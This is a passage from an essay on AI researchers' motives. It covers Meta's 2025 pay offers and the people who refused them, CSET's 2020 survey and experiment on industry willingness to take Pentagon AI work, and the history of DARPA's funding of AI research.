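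Altman had also said that nobody important was accepting. Within days, several researchers left, according to Kopytoff (2025) in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home, and he promised to revise their pay. Gurman and Wagner (2025) named four who left: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Others followed, including Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a later DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, moved for a package reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which Apple did not try to match.

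Altman then wrote to his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries." He also told them that Meta had failed to hire its first choices and had gone far down its list, a claim nobody outside Meta could check.

Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, two investors who joined Meta, were drawn by the excitement of working for an AI heavyweight and the computing power they would have, as well as by money, according to people who knew them (The Economist, *Mark Zuckerberg is spending megabucks on an AI hiring spree*).

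### The people who refused

Meta approached more than a dozen employees of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up of about 50 people led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, and all of them reportedly said no, according to Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer*. Meta first messaged them on WhatsApp, then arranged interviews with Zuckerberg and other executives, and made some of them offers of $200 million to over $1 billion, spread across several years. Outlook Business attributes the refusals to leadership and mission, and TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) also names mission as the likely reason.

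In October 2025 Andrew Tulloch, a Thinking Machines co-founder who had turned Meta down, changed his mind and joined the company. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* reports that the start-up attributed the move to personal reasons, and that Meta had called the rumoured figure of $1.5 billion over six years "ridiculous". Tulloch had previously spent 11 years at Meta, as Calcalist notes. In January 2026 the start-up lost five more people, including the researchers Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Fortune (2026) pointed out that new laboratories cannot match the pay at the tech giants. Turning down an offer shows only what a researcher preferred at the time, and several people at Thinking Machines had different preferences half a year later.

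Other candidates doubted Meta in particular. Goldman reports that several turned it down for OpenAI or Anthropic. One researcher told her that people no longer trusted Meta after it laid off about 3,600 employees early in the year. Erik Meijer, a former engineering director there, thought that no salary would make up for a job that other researchers saw as a black mark. Many candidates already had good pay and all the compute they could want, so Meta could offer them little except more money.

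More money means less to people who are already rich. The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* quotes an industry source who thought that at least a few hundred leading researchers and engineers could afford to retire and would stay only with a company whose vision and leadership they believed in. Das made a similar point to Goldman, that those who could not be bought often had too much money already, but he also thought many more people were "mercenary" than admitted it.

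In principle, a refused offer can show how much a researcher values her job, as Stern's method does. If she earns $5 million a year and turns down $25 million, everything she would lose by leaving must be worth at least $20 million a year to her. But what she would lose includes shares. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025. Thinking Machines was discussing an investment that would value it at $50 billion, at which a 1% stake would be worth $500 million on paper.

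This makes it very hard to separate belief in the mission from interest in money. The people who believe most strongly in a laboratory's plan also expect its shares to rise the most. Altman told an interviewer that if OpenAI succeeded, everybody there would "do great financially". Separating the two motives would require evidence from researchers who turned down more money and had no stake in the laboratory they stayed with. The famous cases of 2025 include no such researchers.

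Counts of everyone who moved are probably more reliable than the famous cases. Seerning cites figures from People in AI, which tracks the careers of AI researchers. Meta made the largest offers in the industry, but over one year it hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, some of whom may have been laid off. In the same data, Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%. Their median tenure was only 0.8 years, but this doesn't show that they tend to leave quickly, because a laboratory that grows from 100 people to 250 in a year will have at least 60% of its staff in their first year even if nobody leaves.

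Nearly all of these people were choosing between companies, so their choices show little about whether they would have worked for a university or an armed force. The companies' bidding did make both harder to choose. Axios notes that the US government was already struggling to recruit researchers, and asks why a talented specialist who could earn tens of millions would take a government job. CSET's respondents had already found government pay unattractive compared with ordinary company salaries.

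### Belief in a laboratory's mission

Storyboard18's *Why Anthropic’s AI talent rejected Mark Zuckerberg’s Rs 862 crore offers* reports that, according to Anthropic's executives, employees had consistently turned Meta down because of Anthropic's mission to make advanced AI safe. The growth figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit a company whose shares were rising quickly. Executives would be unlikely to say that their staff had stayed for the shares, and few people who leave for money say so.

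The CSET survey doesn't help much in distinguishing motives for working on AGI, because its only option of this kind was "positive social impact". A person might work on AGI to cure diseases, to understand how minds work, to become famous, or because she thinks someone more careless will otherwise build it first. The first and last motives would both count as social impact, but someone who wants cures might be happy at any well-equipped laboratory, while someone worried about careless rivals would care a great deal about which one she joined.

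Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked whether the researchers would work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. The question was about changing topic rather than employer, but the answers show how researchers weigh a cause against their existing work. Those who expected AGI sooner were more interested. But many also seemed to consider whether their jobs gave them enough freedom to take on such a project, and whether there was one close to what they already did. Academics were somewhat more interested than people in industry, perhaps because they have more say over their own projects.

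Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of that 15% had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment.

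## Would AI professionals work on Pentagon projects? A 2020 survey

CSET's survey of AI PhDs asked about government jobs in general, so it could not show who would accept military money. A few months later, CSET asked people in the AI industry about this, and *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports their answers. The title quotes respondents' reasons for doing such work and for refusing it.

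Aiken and colleagues searched LinkedIn for people who listed an AI skill, such as machine learning or computer vision, and who worked at companies with many such employees in six American metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and 160 replied, a response rate of 4%. (CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, a later summary, gives 164 replies and a rate of 1.4%, which would mean nearly 12,000 invitations. The original report describes its sampling in much more detail and is probably right.)

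All the respondents worked in industry, 62% at companies with more than 10,000 employees. Asked for their main activities, 60% named engineering and 51% applied research. Few probably saw themselves as working on AGI. The questions were about projects they might do for their current employer, which is a smaller step than leaving to work for a military laboratory.

### Positive, neutral and negative

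The main question was whether respondents felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project with a Pentagon grant or contract. Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and under a quarter negative. Sampling error alone gives the 38% a margin of about plus or minus eight percentage points. Strong feelings were rare. CSET reports that 7% felt extremely negative, which is about six of the 90 people who got a five-answer version of the question. Slightly more felt extremely positive.

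Aiken and colleagues stress that most respondents were positive or neutral. But most were also negative or neutral, so the interpretation depends largely on what the neutral respondents meant. Some may have had no objection to military work, and others may have wanted to know what the project was before taking a position.

In an early version of the survey, 42 people rated Pentagon grants for basic and applied research separately, and they were more positive about the grants for basic research. A majority of the 133 respondents to a later question said they would be more willing to do Pentagon work if the money were for basic research only.

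In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, a study of the Pentagon's calls for AI proposals from 2007 to 2023, Widder (2024) argues that calls for "basic research" still enlist researchers in a warfighting agenda, and that the label shelters them from moral questions about how others will use their work. If so, some respondents who preferred basic research might have been less comfortable with it if they had considered its consequences. But there are other reasons to prefer it. Researchers can usually publish basic research, because it usually counts as fundamental research under Pentagon rules, and many people find it more interesting.

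People who had worked for an organisation with Pentagon-funded projects were more positive than those who had not, especially if they had worked on the projects themselves. Experience may have made them more comfortable with the Pentagon, or people who objected may have avoided such employers. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, though some respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had affected where they worked or which projects they took on.

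Contracting records show that 63% of respondents worked at a company that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015, yet their views were no different from those of other respondents. Aiken and colleagues think many of these employees didn't know about the contracts or weren't involved in them. Only 17% of respondents said they always knew who was paying for their projects. An engineer at a large company may therefore work on a military-funded project without ever having decided whether to accept the money.

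### Reasons for and against

Aiken and colleagues asked respondents for the most convincing reason to work on a Pentagon AI project, first in their own words and then from a list. In the open-ended answers, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding opportunities. Some wanted access to military drones or unusual datasets. One pointed out that Pentagon money for basic research had helped to produce the internet and GPS.

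When respondents chose benefits from the list, they most often picked interesting problems, followed by access to unique resources. Just under half chose civic duty, and a similar share chose the chance to influence the Pentagon. The list had no option for advancing science or doing research that benefits the world, which may be why doing good seemed to matter less. Or people may think of noble reasons first and then recognise the practical ones when they see them listed. The PhDs in CSET's earlier survey showed a similar gap between their ideals and their past choices.

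Fear of doing harm was the most convincing reason to refuse for 59% of respondents. Some objected to anything that might kill people, and others only to offensive weapons or mass surveillance. The next most common reason was restrictions on the research, including limits on publishing and loss of control over the project's direction. Seven people wrote that there was no convincing reason to refuse.

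The list of drawbacks produced much the same order. Respondents most often chose discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work, followed by practical problems: paperwork, security clearances, projects without enough resources, and publishing restrictions. Fewer worried about their peers' opinions or the prestige of the work.

Supporters and opponents of Pentagon work differed in what bothered them. The 17 respondents who were already negative overwhelmingly chose discomfort with how the work would be used, and many also disagreed with the Pentagon's mission. Only one of them chose clearances, and only one chose thin resources. Among the 34 positive respondents, only one disagreed with the mission, and this group was more bothered by clearances and poorly funded projects. Half of the positive respondents counted advancing the Pentagon's mission as a benefit, but none of the negative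 ones did. The negative group is small, but the pattern makes sense because reducing paperwork would not resolve an objection to weapons.

The same difference appeared when Aiken and colleagues asked what would make respondents more willing. Administrative or other non-combat work would sway 45% of the negative group, compared with 25% of the positive group. A greater threat to the United States from foreign adversaries would sway 40% of the positive group but only 9% of the negative group. A rise in foreign threats might therefore widen the disagreement between them.

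Both groups were most likely to choose the ability to provide a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief. Just over 40% of all respondents chose defensive rather than offensive applications, and similar shares chose stronger commitments on safety or on privacy. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, partly with the technology industry in mind, but two-thirds of respondents had never heard of them. After a chance to read them, more than half said the principles made no difference, and nearly all the rest said they were now more willing.

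Relatively few people said that looser publication rules would make them more willing to work on Pentagon projects. There is evidence that many scientists accept lower pay in order to publish, but these respondents had already chosen to work at companies, and most were engineers or applied researchers. A survey of professors would probably have given publication more weight.

### The experiment with five contracts

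To see how much a project's purpose mattered, Aiken and colleagues wrote five contract descriptions, gave each respondent one at random, and asked how willing that person would be to work on the contract.

Two of the contracts used machine learning to predict extreme weather, one for disaster relief in the United States and one for relief around the world with allies. Two others used it in augmented-reality headsets that would make soldiers more effective on the battlefield, one for the United States alone and one with allies. The fifth was for the Pentagon's back-office operations. In every description, the respondent's company had the right expertise and was considering a bid.

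Random assignment spreads people who dislike the Pentagon roughly evenly across the five groups, so any large differences between the groups' answers are probably due to the contracts they read about. Each respondent saw only one description, so they could not adjust their answer about soldiers to look consistent with their answer about storms.

In the table, "willing" combines the answers "very willing" and "somewhat willing." Aiken and colleagues report that 64% of the 118 people in the experiment were willing, so the last two groups combined had 28 or 29 willing people.

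| Contract | People | Willing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disaster relief | 21 | 86% | 65% to 95% |
| Global disaster relief | 26 | 81% | 62% to 91% |
| US battlefield | 19 | 42% | 23% to 64% |
| Global battlefield and back office, combined | 52 | About 55% | 41% to 68% |

The intervals are wide because the groups are small. The 42% for the US battlefield contract is eight people out of 19, and two more willing people would have raised it to 53%. For a share *p* of *n* people, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, runs from

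(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 8/19 and *n* = 19, the middle of the interval is 0.43 and it extends 0.20 either way, which gives 23% to 64%. With 18 willing people out of 21, it runs from 65% to 95%.

So the experiment can't show whether a majority of such people would work on the battlefield contract, but it does show that they were less willing to work on it than on disaster relief. The gap between the two US contracts is 44 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 65 points. The purpose of a project clearly mattered, but its effect could be anywhere from moderate to very large.

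For a more precise comparison, Aiken and colleagues combined the US and global versions and compared average scores on the willingness scale. Disaster relief scored 0.9 points higher than battlefield work and 0.6 points higher than back-office work, and both differences were statistically significant. Willingness did not differ significantly between projects for the United States alone and projects with allies. Respondents who favored "global benefit" in the earlier question were probably reacting to the example it gave, humanitarian relief, rather than to the global scope.

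The descriptions differed in technology as well as purpose, however. A machine-learning engineer might find either weather prediction or augmented-reality headsets dull for reasons unrelated to war. A cleaner test would have kept the technology the same, for example by offering one group work on weather prediction for disaster relief and another group work on weather prediction for planning air strikes. The battlefield contract was also fairly mild, since the headset helps a soldier and does not choose targets. Willingness to build autonomous weapons could be much lower.

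### If the employer made a bid

Respondents also said what they would do if their employer bid for the contract they had read about, and could choose more than one action. Across all five contracts, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. The most common choice was to express interest when the contract was for disaster relief and to avoid the project when it was for battlefield work.

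Some would also raise concerns with a superior, especially about battlefield contracts. Very few would join a public protest, speak out against the bid in public, or resign or threaten to. This is striking, since respondents risked nothing by saying they would resign. In 2018, several Google employees did resign over Project Maven, a Pentagon image-analysis contract.

Most of the actions respondents chose for the back-office contract were against the bid, even though the work had nothing to do with combat. This may exaggerate the opposition, because respondents had more ways to object than to show support. Still, it suggests that the Pentagon's involvement put some people off regardless of the task.

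Avoidance is also much harder for outsiders to see than protest. If a fifth of a company's engineers quietly avoid a military project, the company can usually staff it with others who are interested. The military gets its system, the reluctant engineers keep their jobs, and the public sees no sign that anyone objected.

### The people who did not reply

About 96% of the people CSET invited did not take the survey, and some may have ignored it because they wanted nothing to do with the military. Nearly twice as many people opted out of further contact as replied.

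If half of the 4,000 were against military work, and 2% of them replied compared with 6% of everyone else, CSET would have received 40 replies from opponents and 120 from others. It would have reported 25% opposition, close to its actual result. It would have received the same replies if only 400 of the 4,000 were opponents and 10% of them replied, compared with 3.3% of everyone else. True opposition could therefore have been anywhere from 10% to 50%, or outside that range.

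To check whether the topic was driving opponents away, Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that didn't mention defence or security. The response rate was about the same, though it should have risen if the topic had been putting opponents off. But they sent each trial round to only about 300 people, so a rate of 3% or 4% means around a dozen replies, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Opponents who accepted the neutral invitation could also have left when they reached the questions.

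The survey team also asked people who declined the survey why they had done so. The few who replied said they had received it by mistake, had no opinion, felt uncomfortable or had no time. The survey coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were short of time.

Finally, they compared respondents with the people they had invited. Company sizes matched well and locations fairly well, although San Francisco accounted for 32% of the replies but 39% of AI professionals in the six areas. This shortfall probably had little effect on the results, since respondents on the West and East Coasts had similar views of military work.

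Political trust is a bigger worry because respondents who trusted the government were more positive about Pentagon projects. In the sample, 31% said the government could be trusted most or all of the time, compared with 17% of Americans in a 2019 Pew poll. Nobody knows the figure for AI professionals as a whole. If those who replied trusted the government more than those who did not reply, the survey overstated how willing the industry was. Aiken and colleagues call their results a first step and warn that nonrespondents may have had different attitudes.

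The experiment's results are more reliable than the main split. The people who answered CSET's email were similar across all five groups, so non-response cannot explain why disaster relief was so much more popular than battlefield work. Non-response could still have made every group look more willing than the industry really was.

### Low trust in the military

CSET's respondents were willing to do a good deal of work for the Pentagon, though they did not much trust it. When Aiken and colleagues asked which organisations would develop AI in the public interest, more than three-quarters of respondents trusted academia, and a similar share trusted their own employer. Only a minority trusted the US military, the US government or American technology companies. Since most respondents worked for very large companies, many must have trusted their own employer but not one another's.

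Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They placed high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. About 80% of them worked in academia. The response rate was 17%, which is low but much higher than CSET's. The two surveys covered very different groups, so their agreement about the military makes the finding somewhat more credible. In a 2018 poll, however, the American public had more confidence in the US military to develop AI than in any other body except university researchers.

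Zhang and colleagues also asked whether researchers should work on particular military uses of AI. As in CSET's experiment, the answers depended on the use. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other uses, particularly logistics.

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who opposed an application how they would react if their own organisation took it on. The most common answer was to avoid working on it, followed by expressing concern, so resigning came third or lower. CSET reused the question and added two supportive answers. Its percentages are not comparable because it asked everyone, including people who liked the contract, but avoiding the work was the most common objection in both surveys.

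A person may distrust the Pentagon to manage powerful AI and still be glad to help it predict hurricanes. Some respondents wanted to work with the Pentagon in order to influence it. Respondents also distinguished between parts of the Pentagon, and a majority had a favourable view of DARPA.

### Later surveys

Neither survey appears to have been repeated since 2024. The nearest successor is RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed software engineers and other technical staff at technology companies and defence contractors. It had 1,178 respondents but a response rate of only 1.1%, according to CSET. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, including disaster response, supply chains and the interception of unmanned weapons, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. RAND concluded that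 there was no unbridgeable gap between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon (ExecutiveGov, 2022).

RAND asked respondents what they were comfortable with the military doing, while CSET asked its respondents what they would do themselves. An engineer may be happy for the army to use AI in its supply chains but not want to build the software. RAND's sample also included people who already worked for defence contractors. The Pentagon paid for the study, according to its data safeguarding plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*. If the invitations disclosed this, engineers who wanted nothing to do with the Pentagon had a reason not to reply.

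By 2023, layoffs had made technology workers more interested in secure jobs. In Morning Consult's *Tech Workers Take Another Look at Defense in Light of Layoffs*, 34% said they were more likely than a year earlier to consider military projects, most often out of interest in the projects or for financial reasons. The poll covered 441 American workers, according to Axios' *New poll finds tech workers considering defense work amid layoffs* (2023), and many had general software or IT jobs. The 34% would include people who had gone from very unlikely to slightly less unlikely, because the question measured change. About a fifth opposed any defence contracts at their company, and 48% supported contracts even if the military would use the work in combat.

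More recent surveys have mostly asked about other topics. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries said what worried them most about AI. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) examine how computer science students in Canada and the United States treat ethics when they look for jobs, and note that gaps remain between people's stated values and their actions.

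The attitudes CSET recorded are badly dated, because its respondents answered before ChatGPT and the full-scale war in Ukraine, when military AI usually meant a separate system for a particular task. Engineers at leading laboratories now work on general-purpose models that the military may use for almost anything, so they can't avoid military work just by choosing a different project. Limits on military use have also become a cause among staff. In early 2026, employees of rival laboratories signed open letters backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports.

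## How US military money directed AI research, from 1962 to today

For most of AI's first two decades, American researchers who refused military money had few other sources of funding. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing.

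The armed forces were paying for AI research before ARPA began to fund it. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its start, but the Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many people regard as the first successful AI program. Two of its creators, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, reported on it at the workshop. A year later, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at MIT through a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. According to the National Research Council, they got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of the laboratory's mathematics students.

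### ARPA under Licklider

In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research and hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run it. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, cared more about scientific merit than immediate military use, and missile defence took up most of his time, so Licklider worked largely without direction. According to the National Research Council, ARPA could accept unsolicited proposals, award contracts without competition and commit money several years ahead. By 1965 the office had $15 million, far more than any other agency had for computing research. The office's directors could choose their successors, so Licklider's ideas outlasted his first term.

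At MIT, ARPA paid for Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer. The project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963, and two years later ARPA increased its funding there enough to pay for better computers and five large team projects. Carnegie Mellon received less at first but had substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s. Newell, who worked there, later wrote that nothing like ARPA's support "had been in our wildest imaginings". Living Internet's *IPTO* puts the budgets of the groups that Licklider's office supported at 30 to 40 times a normal research grant, though that is probably a rough guess.

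Licklider justified this spending by saying that AI was essential for advanced command-and-control systems. This justification covered almost everything the researchers wanted to do, including work on language, pattern recognition and automatic theorem proving. They published their results and trained many students, who took the methods to other universities. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA supported well-connected groups without requiring formal competitive review or specific deliverables. Licklider had taught at MIT, sent it a lot of ARPA money, went back there to run Project MAC, and then returned to ARPA.

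The National Research Council describes a two-tier system, with MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) at the top and nine other universities below them. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who had founded the leading university laboratories, all favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to logical rules. Neural networks, which learn from examples, had less powerful supporters, although the Navy had funded the best-known early ones. This looks like the selection effect that Holman and Bruner describe. ARPA had given most of its money to people who already worked on symbolic AI, so it did not have to tell anyone to work on it. But the computers of the 1960s were so slow that neural networks might not have got far even with more money.

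### The Mansfield Amendment

By 1969 many Americans objected to the military's role in universities, largely because of the Vietnam War. Senator Mike Mansfield sponsored a restriction that became section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the Pentagon from using that year's money for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". (Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, but the statute is from November 1969.)

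GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, an audit Mansfield requested, shows that this law had little immediate effect. The Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Only 220 of those were using 1970 money, and they accounted for $8.8 million, about 2% of the research budget. ARPA reviewed its own projects and disqualified none, though histories of AI often give the law as the reason ARPA stopped paying for open-ended research.

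The Pentagon had never defined "direct and apparent", so whether a project passed depended on who reviewed it. In one group of 200 Navy physics projects, the first reviewers rejected five and their superiors rejected 47. The Navy also had a category for projects whose titles or stated objectives failed the test but could pass if rewritten. At ARPA, project managers helped write the statements of military relevance, sometimes with contractors' input. GAO doubted several of these statements, including one for a $9.6 million project to build computer tools for behavioural scientists. It thought that project might suit the National Science Foundation better.

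The strict wording also lasted less than a year. In October 1970 the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced it with a requirement that research have, in the defence secretary's opinion, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", a test that almost any work on computers could meet.

ARPA now required a section on military relevance in every request for a new or extended project, and this requirement outlasted the amendment's wording. It gave managers a reason to prefer projects whose military relevance was easy to explain. ARPA had already been moving in this direction. Its director told Congress that he had reviewed all its projects in late 1967 and early 1968, well before the amendment, and pushed them towards defence where possible. AI had been a small part of larger projects such as MAC, where few people outside ARPA would notice it. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts,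 the new head of the computing office, gave it its own formal programme and budget line, so officials now had to defend it by name. According to the National Research Council, funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, but ARPA wanted more reports and more tangible results.

George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, went further. Expert reviews, including the Lighthill report in Britain, had criticised AI research, and DARPA moved money away from robotics, which hurt SRI badly. That August, McCarthy received a message about his funding proposal. It said that headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". The message, which survives in SAILDART (1975), an archive of the Stanford laboratory's files, also called the "reorientation" of his laboratory's vision research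 very helpful.

This is unusually direct evidence that the sponsor steered research. Within a laboratory it already funded, it objected to one line of work for lack of military use and praised a change in another. McCarthy was hard to steer and continued to work on formal reasoning for the rest of his career, but others in his laboratory had to adapt. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes an account of a Stanford proposal that had strong ideas but did not meet DARPA's needs, so it had to be completely restructured, with milestones added. Les Earnest, who helped run the laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries".

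The rest of the field kept growing. Haigh found that membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. DARPA's new demands mattered most to the laboratories that had depended on its generous funding.

### A thousand words of speech

In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and funded several competing groups.

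The final target also included an error rate below 10%. In the 1976 tests, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY met the target. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and correctly interpreted about 95% of the sentences spoken by five people.

HARPY did this by combining every sentence a user was allowed to say into one large network of sounds. When someone spoke, it searched for the path through the network that best matched the recording, dropping unpromising paths as it went. This works well if the designers know all the permitted sentences in advance, which was possible under the target.

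The difficulty of such a task depends less on vocabulary size than on how many words could come next at each point in a sentence. If the average is *b*, there are roughly *b*ⁿ possible sentences of *n* words. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist who reviewed the programme in 1977, gave an average of 33 for HARPY's test and 195 for the test of a rival system from BBN. That makes about 39 million possible five-word sentences for HARPY and 280 billion for BBN's system. BBN's system understood only 44% of its sentences, but its test language was much harder. The target specified the vocabulary size but not how many words could come next, so it favoured teams that kept the grammar simple.

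DARPA did not pay for the five-year continuation that Roberts had intended. Nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start. Some researchers and DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, while Licklider believed it had met its main objectives but had not produced an impressive enough device. Others blamed DARPA for setting short-term goals in a field that was not ready for them.

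The programme's most valuable result came from James and Janet Baker, who had become interested in speech as students at Rockefeller University. They moved to Carnegie Mellon for the experts and computers that ARPA was paying for, but the funding did not determine their method. Most groups were trying to give their systems knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker might want to say, while the Bakers relied on statistics, such as how often one word followed another. Their system, DRAGON, was HARPY's predecessor, and they later founded a company that sold dictation software based on the same idea.

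When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, it agreed on the tests with researchers in advance and ran them every year. Every group could see which methods worked best and quickly adopted them. The National Research Council credits these evaluations with moving good techniques into products, but adds that they may have narrowed the range of approaches. A group whose original method needed five years to mature would do badly in the first four tests. Widder cites later research that found DARPA's move from patient funding to benchmarks changed the culture of language research as a whole.

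### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced its largest AI programme to date, Strategic Computing, and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. In chapter titles of *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) call Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, the programme's "visionary" and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, its "salesman".

The programme was meant to advance machine vision, speech recognition, expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) and the fast computers they needed. It also had three military demonstrators: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Planners expected each demonstrator to require better general technology, and expected the armed services to take an interest in AI once they saw something they could use.

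The table shows federal AI spending in millions of dollars, calculated from the National Research Council's figures with and without Strategic Computing.

| Year | Basic research | Other applied research | Strategic Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 49 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 31 | 63 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 54.5 | 116 | 252 |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 92 | 257 |
| 1988 | 86 | 73 | 115 | 274 |

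Funding for basic research nearly doubled in these years, so Strategic Computing did not reduce it. But the government classified all of the programme's AI money as applied. In 1988 applied research made up 69% of total AI funding with the programme included, and 46% without it. About 60% of the programme's money went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. University researchers who wanted some of the programme's money would often have to work with one of these companies.

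The demonstrators put the contractors in a difficult position. The Apollo programme had been mostly engineering based on known science, but a vehicle that could drive itself across open country needed discoveries nobody had made. A team with a demonstration due in the spring could not wait for a general theory of vision, so it had to use whatever kept the vehicle on the test road, even if the method was useless elsewhere. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour, but it was far from useful to the Army, and DARPA wound the project down soon afterwards.

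Contractors on the other large projects also struggled to meet their milestones. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed when cheaper workstations caught up with them, and DARPA's interest in high-performance computing shifted from AI to problems such as weather modelling. Military AI had one celebrated success shortly afterwards, when the armed forces used a planning system called DART to organise the movement of troops and equipment during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. A former ARPA director reportedly said that DART had justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI. A former director has an interest in defending the agency's spending, but the remark does show that officials thought the money was for practical military use.

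### An assistant that learns

DARPA returned to general cognition in 2003 with a programme for software assistants that would learn from their users. The programme cost about $150 million over five years. SRI led its main project, CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), which involved more than 300 researchers at some 25 universities and companies. CALO was supposed to manage email, meetings and tasks, and improve without being reprogrammed. DARPA tested it every year to see how much it had learned.

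An office assistant also has military uses, because military staff have meetings and too much email, and the Army later used some of the programme's technology in its command posts. SRI put related work into a start-up called Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. CALO brought together people from many parts of AI who had rarely worked on one system, and set them to work on DARPA's problem of how a system could learn on the job from a single user.

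Tony Tether, DARPA's director at the time, was otherwise known for a narrow view of what was useful. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he made funding for many projects depend on whether an armed service had set aside money to continue them. CALO shows that even a director with such views could fund ambitious research.

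### People who refused

Some American researchers turned this money down. Benjamin Kuipers, who became a Quaker after refusing to fight in Vietnam, finished a doctorate at MIT in the late 1970s on how people form mental maps of their surroundings. In an essay explaining why he takes no military funding, he recalls that the only agency interested in the work wanted cruise missiles that could find their own way. To avoid military money, he switched to AI for medicine, and he returned to maps and robots only years later. He has had a successful career on civilian grants, but these are usually smaller than DARPA's, so a laboratory needs more of them to support the same number of students.

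Terry Winograd became famous around 1970 for SHRDLU, a program that could discuss a simulated world of toy blocks, which he wrote in an ARPA-supported laboratory at MIT. In the 1980s, as a professor at Stanford, he decided not to take military money and explained his reasons in the newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). He kept his post, and his work moved from AI to designing computers for people to use. Refusing military money probably did not force him out of AI, since he had also come to doubt that its methods could produce real understanding of language.

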